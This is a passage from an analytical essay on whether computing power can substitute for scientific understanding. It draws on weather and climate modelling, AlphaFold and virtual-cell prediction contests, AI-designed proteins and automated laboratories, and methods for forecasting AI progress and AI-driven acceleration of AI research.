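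*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026) showed that errors in GraphCast's forecasts could come from either the starting state or the model, and that the errors alone aren't enough to tell which. Vonich and Hakim left the starting states unchanged and adjusted the model separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. Changes described by about 90,000 parameters, equal to 0.25 per cent of the model's total, cut the ten-day error by 86 per cent, about as much as adjusting the starting state did.

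They then adjusted the starting state and the model together, varying how much of the correction went to each. Forecasts of the height of a pressure surface roughly five kilometres up, a standard test, improved by 74 to 80 per cent whatever the split. A good fit to the weather therefore couldn't show whether the starting state or the model had been wrong.

If two weather models start from the same state and make the same error, the starting state is probably wrong. Vonich and Hakim therefore used a second model, Pangu-Weather, alongside GraphCast. The program could change the starting state only if the change improved both models' forecasts. If the change improved only GraphCast's, the program adjusted GraphCast instead. The table gives the average reduction in error over ten days.

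| Correction applied | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, without a referee | 79% | 14% |
| Starting state, with a referee | 31% | 21% |
| Starting state and GraphCast itself, with a referee | 75% | – |

Adding the referee shrank the gap between the two models from 64 to 10 percentage points. The new starting states improved GraphCast's forecasts much less than the earlier ones had, but improved Pangu-Weather's more, so they are probably closer to the true state of the atmosphere. The method can't detect errors that both models share, which is a serious concern because both were trained on ERA5.

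The correction to GraphCast is harder to interpret. If it had repaired a general fault in the model, it should have helped from any starting state. When Vonich and Hakim used it with the original states, it improved forecasts by 7 per cent on the first day but made them 9 per cent worse by the fifth, so it may have been fitting one particular stretch of weather. They write that they are now less certain that their 30-day forecasts show a longer intrinsic limit. That seems right, because an adjustment made with hindsight can lead GraphCast to the right weather from a state that the atmosphere was never in.

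### Forty years of the same range

A climate forecast concerns averages over decades, so it depends much less on the starting state than a weather forecast does. More carbon dioxide traps more heat, and climate scientists want to know how much this shifts the averages.

In 1979 Charney led a study for the US National Academy of Sciences on how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. This warming is called the climate sensitivity. One team of modellers had found about 2°C and another about 4°C, and Charney's group settled on a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

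The fastest computer of the late 1970s, the Cray-1, could do about 160 million operations a second. By 2013 the fastest computer was about 200 million times faster. That year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubled.

Clouds are the main reason. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface. If clouds stayed the same, each degree of warming would let roughly 1.6 more watts escape to space. But warming changes the clouds, and if the change traps an extra c watts per degree, then

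warming = 3.9/(1.6 − c)

How much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles depends on how clouds respond. If changes in the clouds have no net effect on warming, the Earth warms by 2.4°C. If they add 0.4 watts per square metre of heating for each degree of warming, it warms by about 3.3°C, and if they add 0.8 watts, by 4.9°C. These amounts are tiny compared with the roughly 240 watts per square metre that the Earth sends to space, so a modeller has to get a very small change in the clouds right.

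The range finally narrowed in 2020, when Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined three kinds of evidence. They used the warming since the nineteenth century and the climate of the distant past, including the last ice age, when the Earth was about 5 or 6°C colder. They also used research into particular processes, such as satellite measurements of how low clouds change when the sea beneath them is warmer. Each kind of evidence allowed a wide range of values, but few values fitted all three. Sherwood's team put the range at 2.6 to 3.9°C with a probability of two thirds, and the IPCC adopted a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C the next year.

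Very detailed computer simulations of small patches of cloud also helped with this. But running bigger global models had not narrowed the range. The newest generation gave values from 1.8 to 5.6°C, a wider spread than the previous generation's 2.1 to 4.7°C.

Evidence from the last ice age exposed a fault in one of the new models, the American CESM2, which had a climate sensitivity of more than 5°C. When researchers used it to simulate that period, the Earth cooled by more than 11°C, about twice as much as the evidence supports. They later removed an unjustified limit on the number of ice crystals in clouds and calculated cloud processes in shorter time steps, and the sensitivity fell to about 4°C. The first change corrected a rule in the model, while the shorter time steps took more computing, but nobody knew they were needed until the model failed the ice age test.

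### What a finer grid can fix

Many modellers want global models with a grid spacing of one kilometre, instead of the roughly 100 km of a typical climate model. At that spacing a model can represent large storms directly. It also has more realistic mountains and coasts, which should improve predictions of local rain and wind.

Refining ECMWF's present 9 km grid to 1 km means nine times as many columns in each horizontal direction and about nine times as many time steps, or about 729 times the computing. Bauer puts the increase for an ensemble at well over a hundredfold and doesn't expect the next few generations of weather centres' computers to be powerful enough. A thousand times more computing would be enough for the finer grid, but forecasters would also need a starting state at the same level of detail, and present assimilation methods can't handle the way small, fast processes interact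 with large ones.

A one-kilometre grid would not settle the climate sensitivity either. Bauer and colleagues note that it may still be too coarse for the smaller rising currents inside storms, and low clouds over the ocean are even harder to resolve. These clouds form sheets a few hundred metres thick, and whether they last depends on turbulence only tens of metres across. A ten-metre grid would take about a million times more computing than a one-kilometre grid, even without more vertical layers. The model would still need a rule for when cloud droplets freeze or turn into rain, because a typical droplet is only about a fiftieth of a millimetre across.

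## Whether machine learning can replace scientific understanding

GraphCast learned to forecast the weather from data that meteorologists had produced with known equations. It is less clear whether a computer can learn to predict something that nobody has a workable theory of. If it can, more computing power could sometimes make up for missing science, and the two main views would be closer than they look. Protein folding is the best-known case where this seems to have happened.

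### Folding a protein by physics

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins work only after folding into a particular shape. The order of the amino acids largely determines that shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10^47 possible shapes, far too many for a computer to try.

The physical approach is molecular dynamics. A program calculates the force on every atom in the protein and the water around it, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. One step usually covers about two femtoseconds, so simulating a millisecond takes 500 billion steps, and many proteins need longer than that to fold.

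The company D. E. Shaw Research built a computer called Anton specially to simulate proteins. It runs at least ten times faster than conventional machines, according to *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science*, and has simulated up to a millisecond of the motion of ubiquitin, a small human protein. The simulated shapes were very similar to those in laboratory crystals. In 2011 the company's researchers also simulated 12 proteins, which folded into nearly the right shapes. But none had more than about 80 amino acids, and a typical human protein has roughly 400.

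*Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* describes another obstacle besides speed, the accuracy of the force field. A force field is the set of formulas for how atoms push and pull on one another. Researchers mostly set the numbers in these formulas using quantum calculations or experiments on small molecules that they think behave like pieces of protein.

Small errors in them matter because a folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one. If ΔG is the difference in free energy, in kilocalories per mole, then at room temperature

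folded molecules / unfolded molecules = e^(ΔG/0.6)

For a protein of 100 amino acids, ΔG might be 5 kcal/mol, which gives about 4,000 folded molecules for each unfolded one. If the force field understates the advantage of folding by only 0.05 kcal/mol per amino acid, the errors add up to 5 kcal/mol and the simulated protein spends half its time unfolded. A faster computer would calculate this result more precisely, but the result would still be wrong.

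### How AlphaFold does it

Since 1994 researchers have tested their methods for predicting protein structures in a contest called CASP. The organisers give them the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories are still working out or haven't yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. Accuracy improved slowly until 2016, as *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* recounts, and researchers still couldn't predict the structures of difficult proteins.

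*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone in the 2020 contest. That is less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold starts by searching databases for related proteins, mostly from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too. Two positions that keep changing together are therefore probably close. The network builds a table of how each pair of amino acids is related and adjusts the pairs in groups of three, because if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. It then places the amino acids in space and feeds the result back through the network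 several times.

Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public database that held the structures of around 100,000 different proteins. The system also searches sequence databases, one of which covers 2.2 billion proteins. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, and the trained network takes about a minute on one GPU to predict the shape of a protein with 384 amino acids. AlphaFold 2 uses a physical force field only at the end, to correct overlapping atoms, and the team found that this step didn't make the predictions more accurate.

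### What each side can claim

People who think computing is the limit can point out that nobody had to work out a theory of folding. AlphaFold learned to place hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that help hold a protein together, without a formula for them. It may not have needed all those structures either. OpenFold, a rebuilt version of AlphaFold, was nearly as accurate when trained on 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual number. The Protein Data Bank reached 10,000 entries around 1999, although many were near duplicates and biologists then had far fewer sequences to compare.

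People who think science is the limit can point out that those structures came from slow experimental work. Max Perutz began studying haemoglobin with X-rays in 1937 but had a rough structure only in 1959, because he first had to find a way to interpret the images. Even with modern methods, Jumper and colleagues say, a single structure can take months or years. At six months each, 100,000 structures would represent 50,000 years of work. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits decades of experiments as well as DeepMind's methods. But according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021), experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, so AlphaFold added a great deal.

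Both claims are right, but they concern different kinds of knowledge. AlphaFold could predict protein shapes without a theory of folding, but it still needed measurements. When the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, it had seven structures, too few for any learning program to do much with. By 2018 there were enough measurements, but a better way to learn from them was missing, and finding one counts as a gain from computing under the thousandfold test. The limit on predicting protein shapes had moved from knowledge to computing, although the theory of folding was still incomplete.

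### Predicting a cell's response

A protein's shape depends mainly on its own sequence, but a cell's response to a change in one gene depends on thousands of other molecules. Drug companies want to predict these responses. About 90 per cent of drugs fail in clinical trials because they work poorly or have unintended effects, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

Several teams have trained large neural networks, called single-cell foundation models, on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells. They hoped the networks would learn how genes affect one another, much as language models learn from text. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five of these models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple ones.

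One test used data from an experiment in which biologists raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in leukaemia cells. The models could learn from the results for all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had to predict how the other 62 pairs would affect the 1,000 most active genes.

The main comparison was with a rule that multiplies the two single-gene effects, the result the yeast researchers expected when genes don't interact. The rule uses no data on gene pairs, yet every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error.

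Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also looked at the cases where the rule fails, because a simulation would need to get these interactions right. They found 5,035 among 124,000 possibilities, about 4 per cent. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicted no change. The models rarely predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and even more rarely did so correctly.

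In another test, the models predicted the effects of altering genes that were not altered in the training data. None was consistently more accurate than simply predicting the average effect of the alterations in the training data every time. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on similar experiments in a different cell line. Training on atlases of undisturbed cells barely helped. Like recordings of undisturbed brains, these atlases don't show which parts control which others.

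The comparison covered only four datasets, but *Systema* reports similar results on ten, and *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple method did best. In 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a related result for using the responses of some groups of cells to predict the response of another. However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says that "the jury is still out", citing newer tests that use other measures of success, on which foundation models do better.

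### A contest for virtual cells

The Arc Institute's annual contest is a tougher test because the organisers keep the answers secret. In 2025 the entrants received data on the effects of turning down some genes in embryonic stem cells and had to predict the effects of turning down others. The institute itself reported that the models did not consistently beat naive methods. Almost all did worse than the baseline on average error, and some teams raised another score by exaggerating the size of every predicted change. The winners combined a neural network with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* gives more reason for optimism about the data than about the networks, since programs with relevant data could predict some effects almost as well as a repeat of the experiment.

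Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) set a harder task. Entrants saw only undisturbed cells from each new cell line and a list of genes to turn down, and the organisers provided no training set. This task is closer to what biologists need, since many kinds of human cell are hard to grow or alter in a laboratory.

The final round covered 300 genes in three cell lines. The results appear in DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the contest. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, and two independent researchers came second with 0.33. The top five teams all started from real experiments on other cells and adjusted those results to fit the new cells. They could do this because biologists had already reduced the activity of 277 of the 300 genes in leukaemia cells and published the data.

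Illumina (2026) credits its win to its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. The runners-up had no laboratory or foundation model, but carefully combined 222 public datasets from 128 studies. The third-place team had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but still corrected the model's predictions with experimental results.

Even the best entries predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines. For the same genetic change, the ten leading models in an earlier round predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 between cell lines, while the measured similarity was 0.55. They also predicted too many effects. Turning down a gene typically caused a clear change in 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said that the models don't yet add much to a real measurement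 from another cell line.

The 2026 contest therefore mostly supports Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. Computing helped the teams combine experiments, but they relied on earlier experiments that had changed almost every one of those genes in a real cell. The Arc Institute calls data the biggest barrier to an accurate virtual cell and plans more than a billion cell experiments.

### Why some models transfer to new conditions

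Suppose that gene A switches on gene B, which switches on gene C. In liver cells, turning down A also turns down C. In nerve cells, B is always off, so turning down A does not affect C. A program trained only on liver cells may learn that C falls whenever A does, which is wrong for nerve cells. A program that had learned the whole chain could use the fact that B is off in undisturbed nerve cells to predict correctly that turning down A will not affect C there.

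Both programs would do equally well on liver cells, so testing them on more liver cells wouldn't show a difference between them. With data from many kinds of cell, including some where B is off, the weaker program could learn the exception without anyone explaining it, so the variety of the data matters more here than the amount.

AlphaFold had this variety. A protein with an unfamiliar overall shape usually consists of familiar pieces, such as coils and sheets, which obey the same physics in every species. AlphaFold's accuracy drops when it has little evidence, for example fewer than about 30 related sequences. It is also much less accurate for proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with different proteins.

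A program can predict the structures of natural proteins well without having learned the physics. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill took a protein with a pocket that binds the small molecule ATP and, on the computer, replaced all the amino acids that bind it. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs often still put the ATP in the pocket. Molecular dynamics would be a better guide in that case, because it calculates forces from the atoms that are actually there.

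Learned models of cells can also transfer well. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues) describes a Google DeepMind model that predicts how changes to DNA letters affect gene activity. The model works on cell states absent from its training data if it is given their gene activity. At the same precision, it finds twice as many of the DNA changes known to alter gene activity as earlier methods did. It was trained largely on undisturbed cells, which presumably works because the same short DNA patterns occur in thousands of places in the genome, next to different genes, so the data already contain many of the comparisons a biologist would want.

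### Designs that still need a laboratory

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports tests of proteins that the models had designed. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 worked out their three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised programs then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates, and the protein company Onava made and tested them.

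Of 322 protein designs, 35 (10.9 per cent) stuck to their targets. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares this with 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, though the two results aren't strictly comparable. Success varied a lot between targets. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (oaoage, 2026) lists 18 successes for the immune protein IL-17A but only one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells.

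If each design has a 10.9 per cent chance of working, a laboratory needs to test 26 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. For a target like TrkA, it might need to test about 190, assuming that Onava tested similar numbers for every target. Testing was cheap enough for a laboratory to manage either number easily, so nobody had to understand why nine designs in ten failed.

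The models did better when they started from antibodies that already worked. When they redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind to the target, 128 of the 182 new versions (70 per cent) bound to it.

Sticking to a target is also only an early step towards a drug. Researchers still have to find out whether the protein is stable, sticks to anything else, has the intended effect and is safe. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* reports that larger versions of an earlier protein model, trained on more data, scored predictably better on computer tests. But it warns that such tests are "often of limited value" because the gains may not carry over to the real world.

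### Laboratories run by AI

Even if the missing knowledge has to come from experiments, AI might supply it by running them. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, robots made them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six rounds GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures, more than most human teams would have had the patience to design. By the end, the cost of making a test protein was 40 per cent below the previous best.

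In 2023 an automated laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. The task suited a robot because each mixture gave a clear result within hours. Chemists who rechecked the X-ray data argued that the laboratory hadn't made any new materials, and that its software had probably mistaken known compounds for new ones in about two thirds of the cases. The robots had sped up the mixing and heating, but interpreting the results still required people who knew the chemistry.

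Living cells grow at their own pace, as Kelly argued. Many human cell lines double about once a day, so growing a single altered cell into ten million takes a little over three weeks.

Clinical trials are slower still, and their length depends partly on how good the drug is. Suppose that 2 per cent of patients have a heart attack each year and that a new drug lowers this rate to a fraction r of what it was. By a standard formula, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit once it has recorded about

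31.4/(ln r)²

heart attacks in its two equal groups. If the drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks, r is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630. That takes some 35,000 patient-years, for example 7,000 people for five years. If the drug prevents half of them, 65 heart attacks and about 4,400 patient-years are enough.

AI could shorten trials considerably by finding better drugs, even if doctors ran the trials the same way. It could also help recruit patients and handle paperwork. But a one-year trial can't show whether a drug is still safe after five years.

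New instruments also take time to develop, and they may matter most for predicting cells. AI may help invent one that measures most of a cell's state without killing it, but engineers would still have to build it, find out what goes wrong, and check its readings against older instruments' readings. Until then, robots can only collect more of the kinds of data that existing instruments provide.

### When computing can stand in for understanding

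In all these cases, computing helped most when existing measurements already contained the answer in some form. One way to check whether they do is to give a learning program more computing power but no new data. If its errors on new cases keep falling, the existing data had more to teach it. If the errors stop falling while repeated experiments still agree with one another much better than with the program's predictions, the program lacks either the right method or the right measurements. Adding a little data of a new kind can help show which.

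The new case also has to resemble the old ones in the respects that matter, and without a theory it is hard to know which those are. A biologist who knows that gene B links A to C will check whether B is active before trusting a prediction about C, while someone who knows only the program's past scores has no reason to check. Understanding is therefore most useful when conditions change, even if a learned program is more accurate while they stay the same.

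How much understanding people need also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A laboratory loses very little when a protein doesn't stick, so a program that is wrong nine times out of ten can be valuable. But a drug that fails in a late trial may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a government that changes a law for a whole country can't try 26 versions and keep the one that works.

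## Forecasts of AI progress

Most AI forecasters choose a quantity that grows steadily, estimate how much of it an ability needs, and work out when that amount will be reached. For decades the quantity was computing power, and they based their estimates of how much was needed on the human brain. Forecasters rarely try to simulate the people and machines that produce AI.

### Hardware and the brain

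The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina. The retina's nerve tissue detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to match a retina. A brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that tissue, so Moravec put the brain at roughly 10^14 instructions a second. In 1998 he expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

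Ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children*, Moravec had used a lower estimate for the brain, 10^13 operations a second, and expected a supercomputer to match a human before 2010. By 2010 the fastest supercomputer could do about 250 times that many operations a second, but no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph.

In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 operations a second. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by about 2020, and AI to reach human level in 2029. A graphics chip at that price in 2020 was several hundred times too slow. The 2029 date looks far more plausible now than it did when Allen and Greaves criticised him, but his hardware argument does little to support it, because its estimate for 2020 was so far off.

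### Biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing needed to run a mind. Training one takes much more. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computing that would take, so she estimated it from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

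The lowest anchor is the computing a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, it comes to 10^24 operations. The highest is all the computing nervous systems did during evolution. If about 10^21 small animals are alive at any time, and each one's nervous system does 10,000 operations a second, a billion years of evolution comes to roughly 10^41 operations.

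| Anchor | What it assumes | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized network learns from tasks of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with tasks of up to about 12 days | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with tasks of weeks to decades | 15% |
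| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Training has to repeat the work of evolution | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent was for the possibility that all these figures were too low. Task length matters because a network that must run a simulated business for a year before getting feedback needs far more computing for each piece of feedback than one that only guesses the next word.

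Cotra combined these estimates with trends in chip prices, budgets and algorithms. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The trends contributed much less uncertainty than the anchors. If the computing a company can afford, counting gains from better algorithms, grows tenfold every three years, it takes 51 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest. A forecaster who knew the future price of chips exactly could still be unsure whether to expect transformative AI in the first or second half of the century.

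Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, attacked the whole approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that what one needs is almost no guide to what the other needs. He also argued that the computing an AI requires depends on the method, and that nobody could say how much an undiscovered method would need. The same kind of reasoning, he noted, had led Moravec to predict human-level AI by 2010. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were still useful as a loose upper bound, since AI would probably not need more computing than evolution had used.

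Both seem to have been partly right. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. That is 500 times the lifetime anchor, but the evolution anchor is more than a hundred trillion times higher. If AI changes the world after training runs of roughly this size, the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave the least weight, will have been the closest. The upper bound held, but it was too high to help much in predicting the date.

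### Capable AI without a theory of thought

Companies built today's AI by training large networks to predict the next piece of text, then training them further on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers. They did this without anyone first working out how people reason, a step Allen and Greaves had thought necessary.

Progress in AI required new methods and data as well as more computing power. The computers of 2010 were fast enough by Moravec's standard, but researchers still had to learn how to train very deep networks and invent the transformer, the design behind most language models, which was introduced in 2017. They also needed the enormous amount of text people had put on the internet. Most of what they learned was how to make training work, and they learned it largely by trial and error.

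The success of training at scale shows that developers don't need a theory of thought to build capable AI, but it doesn't show that forecasters can predict AI's progress without one. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, but they couldn't tell in advance which cross would resist a new disease. Similarly, AI companies can make a more capable model without being able to explain its abilities or say what the next one will be able to do.

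### What scaling laws predict

What the builders do have is a good formula for one number. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's training loss falls smoothly as the model, its data and its computing grow. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this version:

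loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because the next word in a text isn't always predictable. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations.

DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters and data would take a hundred times as much computing and have a loss of about 1.81. Roughly speaking, the typical probability given to the correct next token would rise from 14 to 16 per cent.

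This kind of formula works well over a wide range. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The formula's constants are less certain than the shape of its curve. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI re-examined DeepMind's data in 2024, they estimated the lowest possible loss at 1.82, compared with DeepMind's 1.69. The two versions give similar predictions for models of Chinchilla's size but differ more for much larger ones.

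A company can't tell from the loss whether its next model will be able to find a fault in a bank's software, partly because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent accuracy per step it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent it succeeds 35 per cent of the time. The ability therefore seems to appear suddenly, even though the accuracy per step rises gradually.

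In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden "emergent" abilities come from the way researchers score the tests. If so, forecasters could predict the jumps by measuring accuracy on each step of a task. But they would have to know what the steps are and how accuracy on them depends on the model's loss, and nobody has a general theory of either.

Trends can also reverse. In one test, models read about a bad bet that happened to win or a good bet that lost, and must judge whether the bet was sensible. Before GPT-4, larger models did worse on this test than smaller ones because they judged the bet by its result. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, although anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected it to do even worse.

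The formula also covers only training on text. It leaves out training models to reason at length about difficult problems and letting them use more computing for each answer, both of which companies have used to improve their models a great deal since 2024.

### Trends in what AI can do

Many forecasters now extrapolate directly from trends in what AI systems can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length, or time horizon, at which a model succeeds half the time. In 2025 it reported that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

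The trend can predict when AI will have an ability only if the forecaster knows what time horizon that ability requires. If the horizon is two working days now and doubles every four months, it will reach a working month in 13 months and a working year in 28. To choose between those dates for when AI could replace a software engineer, a forecaster has to know how long the AI must be able to work by itself, and no measurement of today's models settles that.

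The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its scenario "AI 2027", originally used time horizons in this way. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say this method has "huge weaknesses". They doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They also note that disagreement about whether the trend will speed up can lead to "vastly different predictions". They now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers.

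The measurements may become less reliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says in its full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". A test stops being informative when models pass nearly all of it, and a new test with tasks that take experts several weeks is slow and expensive to make.

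### Computing or ideas?

Forecasts now depend heavily on whether AI can speed up AI research. If it can, the trends will steepen, so forecasters need to know what limits research. Researchers need both ideas and the computing power to test them. AI can supply more thinking and programming, but it can't immediately supply more chips.

Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

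Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, L is research labour from people and AI, and K is the computing power available for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The exponent ρ describes how easily labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Labour and computing power have equal weight.

Suppose AI increases research labour a thousandfold while computing stays fixed. If ρ is −1, labour and computing are strong complements, which means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The formula becomes

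Y = 2/(1/L + 1/K) = 2/(0.001 + 1) ≈ 2

so a thousand times the labour only doubles the pace of research. As ρ approaches 0 the function becomes the one economists call Cobb–Douglas, Y = √(L × K), and the pace rises by √1,000, or about 32 times.

| Exponent ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
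| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Exponents of −0.2 and 0 give almost the same result with ten times the labour, but their results differ threefold with a thousand times the labour. So even good data on today's AI might not be enough to tell which exponent is right for much more capable AI.

People who think computing power is the bottleneck point out that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers have to run tests that use a lot of computing power. People who think ideas matter more answer that a better researcher gets more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments, finding errors before a run starts, and stopping hopeless runs early.

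In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used a decade of data on staff and computing at four AI companies to estimate whether research labour and computing can substitute for each other. They found that the two were easy to substitute if all research computing was counted alike, but almost perfect complements if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The result therefore depended on an assumption that they couldn't check with the data.

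Similar limits apply within research labour. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case in which faster coding can't make up for slow work on other tasks. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI cuts that to zero, they can at most double their output, because the other half of their work still takes as long as before.

### Evidence from the laboratories

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

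Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident the acceleration wasn't explained by faster growth in the computing power used for training. He also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to more complicated work.

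Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. This is an unusual limit on knowledge, because Anthropic already has the missing facts and no scientist has to discover them.

If METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on computing power for training as well as on software, so for AI to double overall progress, software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. In a Cobb–Douglas model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor,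 or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

Cotra's calculation assumes Cobb–Douglas, so it can't show that Cobb–Douglas is correct. But METR's result would be hard to explain if the exponent were −1 and computing power were fixed, because software progress could then at most double, however much labour AI supplied.

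Computing for experiments probably wasn't fixed, however. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Tripling progress through labour alone requires about seven times as much labour. If computing grows too, tripling both is enough, and computing accounts for almost half of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50 per cent, not 80.

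Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. Researchers were using the company's coding agent more by then, but they also had more computing power, so the agent alone may not explain the record.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

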